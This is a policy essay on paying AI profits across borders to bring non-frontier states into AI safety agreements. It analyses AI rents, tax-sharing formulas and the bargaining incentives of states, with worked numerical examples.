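# Can sharing AI profits across borders bring non-frontier states into safety agreements?

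## The proposal and the argument for it

International AI profit sharing is a proposal for countries whose companies develop the most capable AI to pay part of the resulting profit to other countries. In return, those countries would join and comply with an AI safety agreement.

A country of thirty million people might have no developer of leading AI models and buy AI services for its banks, hospitals and ministries from companies in California. The United States, or a fund it finances, could offer that country's government, say, $100 million a year. In exchange, the government would license large data centers, track the AI chips that enter its ports and keep out systems that have failed a safety test. If inspectors found that it had stopped doing these things, the funder would withhold the next payment. Such a payment is a transfer, meaning money or something of monetary value that a state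 receives for joining an agreement or complying with it.

### Who would pay whom

A frontier state is one that hosts developers of the most capable AI models. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) listed mainly the United States and China, and thought that France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates might join them later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Every other country is a non-frontier state, and these countries vary widely: Taiwan manufactures advanced chips, some Gulf states host large data centers, and many African and Caribbean countries only import AI services.

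AI profit is concentrated in a few places because a company trains a model once, at great cost, and can then sell its use almost anywhere. When a hospital in Nairobi pays to use a model, part of the fee covers computing and staff, and part rewards investors for their money and risk. Anything beyond what is needed to keep that investment, work and risk-taking in the business is AI rent. It goes to the owners of the model and of the scarce resources needed to run it, few of whom are in Kenya. The proposal targets rent and leaves ordinary profit alone because a government can, in principle, take some of the rent without driving the business away.

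Frontier states could also share computing power or access to models, but Dennis and colleagues warn that some of these options could spread dangerous capabilities. Sharing cash avoids most of that risk. In their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that financial proceeds give recipients the most flexibility. However, they expect serious difficulty in implementing such a scheme and doubt that money alone would satisfy countries that want to help build the technology.

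### What the recipient would have to do

A safety agreement here means an agreement between states that limits or supervises dangerous AI development and use. Most published drafts concentrate on developers, yet a good many of the duties would fall on countries that have none. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full draft for a coalition under American and Chinese leadership. Between them the two works suggest six duties for a non-frontier state:

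- Refuse to host unsupervised training. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps that a run takes) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities.
- Enforce chip controls. Customs officers would follow shipments, sellers would report transfers, and the state would block exports to countries outside the agreement.
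- Make cloud companies check their customers. A company that rents out computing power would have to know who is renting it and for what, much as a bank must know its depositors.
- Buy only certified systems. One plan that Scholefield and colleagues describe would certify whole states, and a certified state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.
- Report incidents. Companies would have to tell the authorities about harm caused by AI, and citizens would have a way to do the same.
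- Admit inspectors, both on a routine schedule and at short notice when another member suspects a breach.

These duties burden some countries much more than others. A state with no large data centers gives up almost nothing today by refusing unsupervised training, though it may be giving up a future industry. The rule on certified systems could hurt it immediately if the cheapest model its firms use comes from an uncertified supplier.

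As of December 2026, no binding global safety agreement exists. Scholefield and colleagues call the Council of Europe's 2024 convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but it centers on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is a diplomatic statement, and the nine governments listed in the version on Government.nl include neither the United States nor China. In late November the UN Secretary-General was still calling on states to begin discussions, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

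### Five premises

The argument has to establish that transfers can bring non-frontier states into a safety agreement and keep them there. It depends on five premises and fails if any one of them is false.

1. AI rents are large, and someone is able to share them.
2. The consent of non-frontier states matters.
3. A transfer can beat what those states would get by refusing.
4. The payer will keep paying.
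5. Other members can detect a breach and punish it.

Competition could eliminate the rents before any government can collect them. Clare and colleagues note that the price of using advanced models through APIs is falling fast, and that people in over 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times. Where prices fall close to cost, customers abroad already benefit from cheap services, and little profit remains to share. It would count against the premise that governments will have large AI profits to share if the leading companies' sales kept growing while their profits never rose above a normal return, or if the companies made large profits that no government willing to share them could collect.

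Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to dangerous development must cover all countries. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that without wider enforcement, the next developer would probably undo a deal between the two powers within a couple of years. They also cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same model would need about one twenty-seventh of the computation after three years, and many more countries could host the training run. But they do not conclude that every state must be paid. They expect a coalition of the United States and China to draw in nearly all the others through its influence, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions for reluctant states. If the two countries could prevent dangerous training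 elsewhere just by controlling the chip supply, they would gain little by paying most other states to consent.

Whether a transfer can beat refusal is partly a matter of arithmetic. A state's outside option, O, is what it gets if it refuses, including any offer from a rival. Let C be its cost of complying, T the transfer, and S the extra safety that it enjoys because it joined. The participation condition, that the state be at least as well off inside as outside, is then

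T + S − C ≥ O.

For a small country, S is close to zero because it enjoys most of the safety that others create whether or not it joins. It is therefore tempted to be a holdout, a state that stays out to get the benefit free or to push up its price. Suppose that compliance costs the country $50 million a year, a rival offers it $30 million, and S is worth $5 million. The lowest transfer it would accept is $75 million. The payer will offer no more than the value it places on that country's compliance, so if that value is $60 million, there is no deal.

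*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to two states racing to develop AI. A leading state that is confident of winning, values victory highly and thinks catastrophe unlikely will stay out of a treaty, but the trailing state can persuade it to join by offering concessions. Under the profit-sharing proposal, the stronger party would instead pay the weaker one, which raises the question of what the stronger party gets in return.

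Rival offers have begun to appear, though what they will provide is not yet clear. Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to found an AI organization based in Shanghai, as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), and membership may come to carry benefits. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes another route, in which middle powers pool their resources and build frontier systems together. The premise that profit sharing can bring states into safety agreements would be in doubt if governments turned down substantial money in favor of either alternative, or if each new signature led the remaining states to raise their price.

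The payer would also have to keep up a yearly transfer through elections, recessions and opposition from its own voters. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests that taxes on relevant companies could finance income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. For Americans, that support would be a claim on much the same money. Amodei also wants a coalition of democracies that is attractive to join and damaging to stay outside, but its members would get chips, trade, shared defense and help with deploying AI rather than cash. An exporting country can supply several of those at a profit, whereas a cash transfer is only an expense. The payer also has less to lose by stopping once a recipient has turned away a data center and the investor has built it elsewhere. If a home state (in tax, the state where a multinational has its headquarters)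 agreed to share profits and then withdrew when its companies objected, that would be direct evidence against the premise.

Conditionality means making a transfer depend on conduct that others can check. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Verification is easier because a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. A customs office that lets a few crates of chips through is much harder to catch. Even a proven breach won't stop the payments if the payer needs the offending state for another reason, such as a military base or a chip factory. Repeated discoveries of smuggled chips in a country that kept receiving payments would show that the condition was not being enforced.

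### Price, aid, compensation and entitlement

Governments already discuss several kinds of AI payment that look alike in a budget but have quite different justifications. A useful way to distinguish them is to ask what happens to the money when the recipient breaks the safety rules.

Money paid for a state's consent to a safety agreement stops if the state breaks the agreement, whereas aid depends on need. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for instance, proposes AI development funds, set up through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, to pay for research, infrastructure and public data in poorer countries. Those countries would need the infrastructure just as much after a lapse in chip control. Dennis and colleagues draw a related distinction between altruistic motives for sharing, such as growth in poor countries, and strategic ones, such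 as tying benefits to compliance with safety protocols.

Compensation is owed because of harm. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed in November, when asked, that a frontier lab should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, allAfrica reported. The lab would owe the money because of the hack, and Barbados would not have to promise anything in return.

A market country, the tax term for a country where a company's customers are, may instead see a share of the profits as an entitlement, holding that justice gives it the right to tax profit earned from its residents. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) come close to this view in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*. They write that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that the word "benefits" appears to deny the extractive roots of the profits. They cite the precedent of global health, where countries that give researchers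 access to genetic resources usually fail to obtain the benefits of the work, including pandemic products.

This disagreement affects how much a payer must offer. Suppose the government of the country whose lowest acceptable transfer was $75 million believes it is already owed $60 million in tax on AI profits. It will regard the first $60 million of any offer as overdue and want the $75 million on top of that, for a total of $135 million. If the payer suspends payment after a breach, the country's voters will see this as confiscation, and their government may respond by imposing its own tax. Dennis and colleagues observe that people who care about self-determination see leverage over recipients as a danger, while some who pursue geopolitical aims see it as an advantage. A payer could settle the tax claim first, without conditions, and then offer money for safety separately, but this would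 be much more expensive.

### What tax bargaining can and cannot show

Nobody has yet tried the AI bargain, so most of the evidence has to come from similar cases. For profit sharing, the closest is the long dispute over who may tax multinational companies, especially American technology companies. The profits in that dispute are largely mobile rents, meaning that the company earning them can change where it books them and pays tax, usually by transferring intellectual property on paper. An AI company can do the same with the rights to a model. The United States is home to most of the largest companies and can retaliate against governments that tax them. More than a hundred governments claim a share, and each has some reason to tax the profits on its own instead of waiting for a common deal. Several of the companies, including Google and Microsoft, are now large AI businesses too.

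Governments in that dispute have tried taxes on local digital revenue, a plan to reallocate taxing rights and a global minimum tax. In each case, a powerful home state faced giving up money, or letting others collect it, for the sake of an agreement. The record is therefore most useful for judging whether anyone can share the rents and whether the payer keeps its word.

Tax deals are much weaker evidence on the value of consent and the detection of breaches, because they divide money while a safety agreement restricts conduct. When a country stays out of a tax deal, the others lose some revenue, but they can sometimes write rules to collect what it left untaxed. They have no similar way to compensate for a state that hosts a dangerous training run. A company that underpaid its taxes can also pay the balance later with interest, but no payment can bring back copies of a dangerous model once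 they have spread. Treaties that paid states to give up a chemical or protect a forest are the better guide to the part of the bargain that concerns conduct.

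## What AI rents are and who can tax or share them

No company reports its AI rent, so a government that wanted to share the rent would have to estimate it from the company's revenue, costs, several measures of profit and share price. The government would have little to offer other countries if its estimate were too low, and would drive investment away if it were too high.

### Rent, profit and share value

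To measure rent, one must first subtract what Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, call the normal return: the return that investors require, given the risk, to put their money in at all. For a given year:

rent = revenue − operating costs − (required return × capital invested).

A hypothetical AI company with revenue of $200 billion and operating costs of $140 billion has an accounting profit of $60 billion. If investors have put in $300 billion and require 12% a year from such a risky business, $36 billion of the profit is normal return and $24 billion is rent. If the company had needed only $100 billion of capital, $48 billion of the same profit would be rent.

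Revenue is a poor guide to AI rents, and the two leading American developers count it differently. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

A company's share value is what investors will pay today for all the profit they expect it to make, including the normal return. It can be very large even when the company is currently losing money. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. Less than three weeks earlier, the company had disclosed a quarterly operating loss.

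Users also gain from AI services. A hospital that would pay up to $1 million for a service but pays only $200,000 gains $800,000, which economists call consumer surplus. Price cuts turn rent into consumer surplus. Lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Some of that money stayed with customers abroad without a treaty. But a general price cut doesn't work as a reward for safety, because it reaches buyers in countries that tolerate chip smuggling as well as in those that stop it.

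### Where the profit is

Most of the visible profit is in chip design. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Its operating income was almost three times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in their latest quarter, which was about $27 billion.

TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. These companies have few rivals, so part of their profit is probably rent, which their home governments can already tax. A scheme that paid every non-frontier state would therefore include some that collect AI rents of their own.

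Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, but their AI profit is hard to isolate because their accounts combine AI with storage, databases and other services. Anthropic's costs give a hint of it. The company spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic's filing states that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, Nolan reported. The extra money goes to whoever had chips available when demand jumped. This premium may not last, because new data centers should make capacity less scarce. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion in future spending, most of it for computing and infrastructure.

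Model developers earn much less. Dina reported that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for each dollar it took in. Its 2025 loss was $21 billion according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and about $38.5 billion according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), which used audited accounts. Spending of $34 billion minus revenue of $13 billion gives the $21 billion loss, so the other $17.5 billion or so presumably came from items outside ordinary operations.

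Anthropic is closer to breaking even, though its result also depends on the measure. In the third quarter it earned about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, before stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations. After those costs, it lost $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. A treaty that promised "a share of Anthropic's profit" without defining profit could refer to any of these figures.

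Companies that use AI may profit from it as well. A bank that automates its paperwork saves money, but if its rivals do the same, competition will push it to pass most of the saving on to customers. Such companies exist in every country, and their own governments can tax whatever savings they keep as profit.

Large AI profits therefore exist, but a levy on model developers alone would have raised almost nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic in the third quarter. To collect much money in 2026, a government would also have to tax the chip designers.

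### Rent or reward for risk

A government could take the whole $24 billion of rent from the company with $300 billion of capital, and investors would still get the 12% they require. If it took $40 billion, they would get less than 7% and make new investments elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to monopoly profits and to things that nobody can produce more of, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbital slots and perhaps some unique datasets.

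They also object that a high profit may be the reward for a gamble that could have failed. Suppose ten companies each invest $10 billion in a new kind of model. Nine lose everything and the tenth earns $130 billion. Together, the companies invest $100 billion and get back $130 billion, a return of 30%. If 30% is the least they would accept for such a gamble, none of the winner's profit is rent. A 50% tax on the winner's gain of $120 billion would leave the companies with $70 billion for their $100 billion, and they wouldn't invest again.

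A cash-flow tax avoids this in theory. Companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but cannot deduct interest, and the government refunds losses at the same rate it taxes gains. At a 50% rate, the government would refund $50 billion to the ten companies when they invested and later take $65 billion of the winner's $130 billion. Investors would put in $50 billion of their own money and receive $65 billion, still a 30% return. The government would collect rent only if returns exceeded 30%.

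The refunds make such a tax hard to introduce. Even at a rate of 20%, a government would owe OpenAI about $2 billion for its third-quarter loss. Few legislatures would pay that to a company whose shareholders include some of the world's richest investors, but without the refunds the tax penalizes risk-taking.

Governments can have good reason to tax AI profits even when they are unsure how much of them is rent. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government that cannot separate rent from normal return, and cannot raise enough from taxes on consumption, should tax the two together at a higher rate than it would if there were no rent. In some cases, the presence of rent seems fairly clear. NVIDIA returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in one quarter through dividends and share purchases, so it evidently did not need that money for its operations. Part of this rewards those who backed the company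 long before AI chips sold well, but investors would very likely have funded the next chip even if they had expected to keep less than 67% of sales.

### Payments that follow the market

Even a correct estimate goes out of date quickly. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and American stock indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, so a fund that owned 1% of the company would have lost more than $2.5 billion during the day's trading. The general fall in prices reflected a change in investors' expectations rather than current earnings, since NVIDIA's operating income had just risen by 22% from the previous quarter.

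Payments linked to profit would also be unsteady. Five percent of Anthropic's operating profit would have come to $49 million in the second quarter and nothing in the third, but customs officers and inspectors need their salaries in both quarters.

A transfer that is large enough on average can still be too small in some years. In the earlier example, the country's lowest acceptable transfer was $75 million a year. A payment that alternates between $20 million and $140 million averages $80 million, but every other year the country would do better outside the agreement. The payer could smooth the payments by averaging profits over several years or by building up a reserve in good years. It could also promise a fixed sum and bear the risk itself, which makes sense for a frontier state with a large budget.

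### How a company moves its profit

AI rents can also leave a country on paper while the engineers and computers stay where they are. Suppose a California company sells $100 million of AI services a year to German customers. Staff and offices in Germany cost $10 million and computing costs $25 million, so the profit is $65 million. At a German tax rate of about 30%, the tax would be $19.5 million. The company can reduce that tax in five steps.

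1. It sets up a subsidiary in a country that taxes profit at 5%.
2. The subsidiary buys the right to use the model outside the United States, preferably before the model has proved its worth, when a low price is easier to defend.
3. A second subsidiary, in Germany, signs up customers and collects the $100 million.
4. The German subsidiary pays its local costs and an $85 million license fee to the owner of the rights. That leaves $5 million of profit in Germany and a tax bill of $1.5 million.
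5. The owner of the rights pays for the computing, books the remaining $60 million as profit and pays $3 million in tax.

The total tax falls from $19.5 million to $4.5 million. The method depends on the license fee, which is a transfer price, the price one part of a company charges another. Tax law generally requires this price to match what unrelated companies would agree on. But developers rarely sell the rights to a frontier model on the open market, so a German tax inspector has few prices to compare the fee with. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes transfer prices as easy to manipulate.

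Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* cites estimates that profit shifting costs governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year. It also gives the example of Google, which pays over 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States, its home state, but earns less than half of its revenue there. A country where Google only has customers receives little tax whether the profits are shifted or taxed in the United States.

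Some AI rents are much harder to move than others. A company can transfer a chip design or the rights to a model by contract, but a chip factory or a data center and its grid connection stay in place for decades. The host government can tax the profits from these facilities with less risk that the owner will move them, although the owner may build the next one elsewhere.

### What developing countries could lose

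Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI could make some developing countries poorer in absolute terms by reducing the need for what they sell, such as raw materials and low-wage labor. In their simplest model, rich countries combine skilled labor with imported natural resources. Suppose that resource exporters receive 40% of the value of world output, and that AI helps factories use materials more sparingly, so the share falls to 30%. World output would have to grow by a third for the exporters' income to return to its original level. If output grew by 10%, their income would fall by 17.5%. Similar reasoning applies to countries that export clothing or call-center services, once machines can provide them more cheaply.

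Within one country, a government could tax the winners from AI and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no system exists for doing this across borders, and they doubt that governments focused on their own citizens would want one. They also expect AI to favor very large companies. The countries that host these companies could become "superstar countries" that keep all the rents, and they would have a reason to shield the companies from foreign regulators.

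So far, this prediction fits chip design better than model development, where OpenAI and Anthropic have been cutting prices. Low profits at the developers would not protect a garment-exporting country, because its losses come from the spread of automation, which cheap models speed up. Profit sharing might therefore pay the country least in the years when its losses were greatest.

### Ways to share and whose consent they need

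Some of the proposals need only a company's agreement, and others need that of many governments.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The amount would depend on a company's annual profit relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would give nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world product, 1% of the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the slice between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

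In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. The first $268 billion is exempt. The company owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of the profit. For a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of ever reaching that level, the paper's estimate of the expected cost of signing is about $649 million in present value, which is low because the windfall was unlikely and far away.

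If world product is about $120 trillion, the first payments under the clause start at an annual profit of $120 billion. NVIDIA's net income was $65.3 billion in its latest quarter. At that pace it would earn about $261 billion a year, already above that threshold, and would owe $1.4 billion. The hypothetical company with a profit of $60 billion would owe nothing.

A Windfall Clause needs only the company's consent, and the money can be spent in any country. O'Keefe and colleagues consider both to be advantages over tax reform, but they concede that taxation might be better overall and worry that companies would avoid paying through loopholes or creative accounting. The clause is also incomplete as a tool for safety agreements, because its payments go to the common good whatever a government does. Those who distribute the money would have to add safety conditions themselves.

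Shares in a global fund would give other countries part ownership of AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood favor public holdings in these companies as a kind of insurance, since returns stay modest if AI stalls and rise if it transforms the economy. They mainly have national funds in mind, and a global one would need either companies willing to hand over shares or governments willing to buy them. The market price already includes the rents that investors expect, so a fund that pays full price can expect only a normal return. To share rent, it has to get the shares free or at a discount, which requires the agreement of existing shareholders or the home state's lawmakers. Cash may also be slow to arrive. NVIDIA earned $2.70 a share in its latest quarter and pays a dividend of $0.25, so a fund with 1% of the company would receive about $60 million of the roughly $650 million that its stake had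 earned.

A frontier state could pay other countries from its own budget. Its government and legislature would have to agree, but no foreign country would have to change its tax law. No one would have to identify the rent either, because the money could come from ordinary taxes. Paying $100 million a year to each of a hundred countries would cost $10 billion a year, about 3% of NVIDIA's operating income at its latest pace. The United States could afford this, but Congress might not keep approving it.

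Windfall Trust would work through the tax deal that more than 140 countries have negotiated at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets many international tax rules. It suggests raising the global minimum tax on large multinationals from 15% to perhaps 25%, and roughly estimates that this would bring in at least $400 billion a year. The California company with $60 million of profit in a low-tax country would pay $9 million there at the current minimum and $15 million at the proposed one, before any allowances, up from $3 million. If the low-tax country declines to collect the tax, other countries can collect it instead. However, the plan needs the consent of the United States, at least in practice, because American multinationals are currently exempt.

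A higher minimum tax would not by itself share much AI profit across borders. The extra revenue would go largely to the countries where companies book their profit or have their headquarters. A country that only buys AI services would benefit if one of those governments passed the money on.

### The Amount A formula on an invented company

Windfall Trust's other suggestion would give taxing rights directly to market countries. It builds on Amount A, the OECD plan to let those countries tax part of the largest multinationals' profit. Amount A never took effect, mainly because of American objections. It would treat profit above 10% of revenue as residual profit, a rough stand-in for rent, and let market countries tax a quarter of it, divided among them in proportion to sales.

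Take again the company with revenue of $200 billion and profit of $60 billion. Ten percent of revenue is $20 billion, so the residual profit is $40 billion, and a quarter of that is $10 billion. A country with 1% of the company's sales may tax 1% of the $10 billion, or $100 million. If its tax rate is 20%, it collects $20 million. In general,

tax collected = tax rate × share of sales × 25% × (profit − 10% of revenue).

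Windfall Trust would raise the 25% figure to 30%, 40% or even 50%. The table shows what the same country would collect at different levels of profit, with revenue still at $200 billion.

| Company's profit | Residual profit | Tax collected if market countries get 25% | Tax collected if they get 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $30 billion | $10 billion | $5 million | $10 million |
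| $60 billion | $40 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $100 billion | $80 billion | $40 million | $80 million |

The formula excludes the first $20 billion of profit, so when profit halves from $60 billion to $30 billion, the amount that counts falls from $40 billion to $10 billion and the country loses three-quarters of its revenue. This makes the revenue even less stable than the profit it comes from.

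The formula's great strength is that it starts from the company's worldwide profit, so moving the rights to a model from California to a low-tax island doesn't change the result. It measures rent less well because it ignores how much capital the company needs. The invented company had $24 billion of rent if it needed $300 billion of capital and $48 billion if it needed $100 billion, but the formula gives $40 billion in both cases. As AI companies spend more on data centers, a formula that exempts a fixed 10% of revenue will increasingly count the normal return on that investment as rent.

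Market countries have to adopt the rule, and the countries that now tax the residual profit have to give up part of their claim, or the company will be taxed twice on the same profit. Giving market countries a larger share would change the total tax unless tax rates were the same everywhere, although Windfall Trust maintains that the total would not change. Moving $10 billion of profit from a country that taxes it at 5% to countries that tax it at 20% raises the company's bill from $500 million to $2 billion. If the company had instead booked the $10 billion in the United States, where the federal rate is 21%, the American government would lose $2.1 billion.

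A taxing right is also an awkward way to pay a state for keeping safety commitments. The recipient state collects the tax itself from a company that does business there, so the frontier state has no payment to withhold after a breach. The treaty would need a clause suspending the right, and the offending state's own tax office would have to comply with it.

The sums are small as well. The country with 1% of sales would collect $75 million from the invented company only if the company's profit reached $170 billion at the 25% share, or $95 billion at the 50% share. Many poor countries would have far less than 1% of sales, and one with 0.1% would collect $2 million instead of the original $20 million. Korinek and Stiglitz likewise warn that a formula based only on sales may disadvantage developing countries, though it is harder to manipulate than others.

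Based on their reported third-quarter operating results, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had any residual profit to share. At the pace of its latest quarter, NVIDIA would give market countries about $66 billion a year in profit to tax. But 93% of its revenue comes from data center products, so if the rule counts a sale where the chips arrive, most of the right to tax that profit would go to the United States and other countries with many data centers. A country that only imports AI services would get almost nothing.

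## What a non-frontier state's consent is worth and what it costs

A tax formula sets a country's payment by how much AI it buys. A payer that wants safety cares instead about what the country could do if it refused to join. Taiwan buys a small share of the world's AI services, but a safety agreement that Taiwan ignored would probably fail.

### What each state can withhold

The states in the strongest position make things no other country can yet supply. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, describes the AI chip supply chain as extremely narrow because TSMC makes almost all the processors in only a couple of plants and ASML has no competitor in the most advanced chipmaking machines. If Taiwan let TSMC sell to anyone, a limit on who may own AI chips would soon have little effect. Unrestricted sales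 of ASML's machines would take longer to undermine the limit, because buyers would still have to build a chip factory and learn to run it.

Some Gulf states host large data centers, and their consent matters because an export ban can't remove the chips they already have. The MIRI team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. It expects trade and technology to be a strong incentive, since most of these countries depend on the United States, China or both. A host that can't buy new chips also loses bargaining power each year as its existing ones wear out and become obsolete.

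Other states, such as France and Canada, have universities, capital and electricity and might build much stronger models later. Their power to disrupt an agreement is mostly in the future, so it is hard to value. A French government that renounced independent frontier training would give up an industry that might earn billions or might never exist, and it would naturally seek compensation based on the higher estimate.

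Most countries only import AI services. Their main assets are a vote in international bodies and a market. Their votes would help a treaty's supporters argue that it was more than a cartel of two powers, though the dollar value of that is hard to estimate. A market can give a country more bargaining power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies admit AI services to the world's largest markets only if the services meet verifiable safety standards, so that developers need to be safe to make a profit. This would give bargaining power to a bloc the size of the European Union, but not to most small countries. The country that would collect $20 million from the tax formula accounts for 1% of the invented company's sales, and few developers would change their plans to keep 1% of their sales.

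### Paying the states that matter least

A payer could easily fill an agreement with the wrong members. Suppose it offers every state $100 million a year. Eighty importing countries, each of which would spend $10 million a year on compliance, sign immediately. A country that would lose $300 million by turning data centers away refuses. The offer is too small to sway the Dutch government, since ASML sells tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines a year. The payer now spends $8 billion a year, and the places best able to host a dangerous training run are still outside the agreement.

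Models of environmental treaties give a similar result. Pavlova and de Zeeuw found that large stable coalitions form only if they include countries that benefit a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution (as summarized in Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues' 2026 literature review, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*). Such countries contribute little, so including them gives the agreement many more members without cutting emissions much further.

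The states that matter most may also want something other than money. Taiwan and South Korea are rich and have hostile neighbors, so military protection is probably worth more to them than any plausible transfer. Other states want assured access to the best models. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and Fable, a more limited version, though it later lifted the restriction. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was giving institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) suggests that some countries' best option may be a position in the supply chain that they can use to secure continued access.

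This is a strong objection to a flat payment for every state. It is weaker if the payer negotiates with each state separately, offering defense to Taiwan, chips to a Gulf state and cash to a poorer host. But cash from AI profits would then be the main inducement for only a few of the states whose membership matters.

The list of important states could grow, however. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If this continues, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 400 in five years, few enough to fit in a single warehouse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that falling costs will make purely physical containment "completely ineffective" and adds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have already spread much of the potential for harm. The MIRI team has more faith in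 chip controls and thinks a state with little computing power would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

Which view is right depends partly on the danger. If the danger comes from a fixed capability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, every state that can obtain 400 chips will eventually matter. If it comes only from the most advanced systems of the day, and those continue to need enormous numbers of chips, most importers will stay unimportant.

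Companies and researchers can also move. The MIRI team points out that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so a non-member could gain a lot from attracting a handful of them. Members might also secretly send forbidden research abroad. A country without an AI industry can host this work if its law is permissive and its government is willing to ignore it. But a developer training a large model there would still have to get the chips past export controls.

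These possibilities give the payer a reason to sign up importers early, while they give up almost nothing by refusing unsupervised training. But a government that accepts $10 million a year when it has no data centers will reconsider when an investor offers it $300 million. Early signatures are therefore worth little if states can leave without penalty. In Grabisch and colleagues' model, penalizing countries for leaving can enlarge the stable coalition. Under the MIRI team's draft treaty, a state that withdraws must spend twelve months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters. If it later races toward superintelligence, it faces sanctions, cyberattacks and seizure of its hardware.

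### Why states stay out

Even a government that fears dangerous AI has a reason to leave safety work to others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues consider whether AI safety is a public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it contributed, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the rest. If so, each country can free-ride, benefiting from safety that others pay for, and together they spend too little.

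The economist Scott Barrett worked out much of how free-riding affects treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to stay, given what the others would do if it left. Economists test this with two conditions first used for price-fixing cartels. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

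Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a model simple enough to work by hand. Let z be the number of countries that comply, c the cost of complying, and d the benefit that each complying country gives to every country, including itself. In the simplest version,

payoff to a country that complies = dz − c

payoff to a country that does not = dz.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 countries, that complying costs each one $100 million a year and that d is $40 million. One country acting alone would spend $100 million to gain $40 million. If two complied, each would gain $80 million, still less than the cost. If three complied, each would gain $120 million, or $20 million after costs. If one of the three left, the other two would do better to stop complying, and the one that left would lose its $20 million. The coalition of three is therefore internally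 stable. A fourth country gets $120 million without complying and would get only $60 million after costs if it joined, so it stays out.

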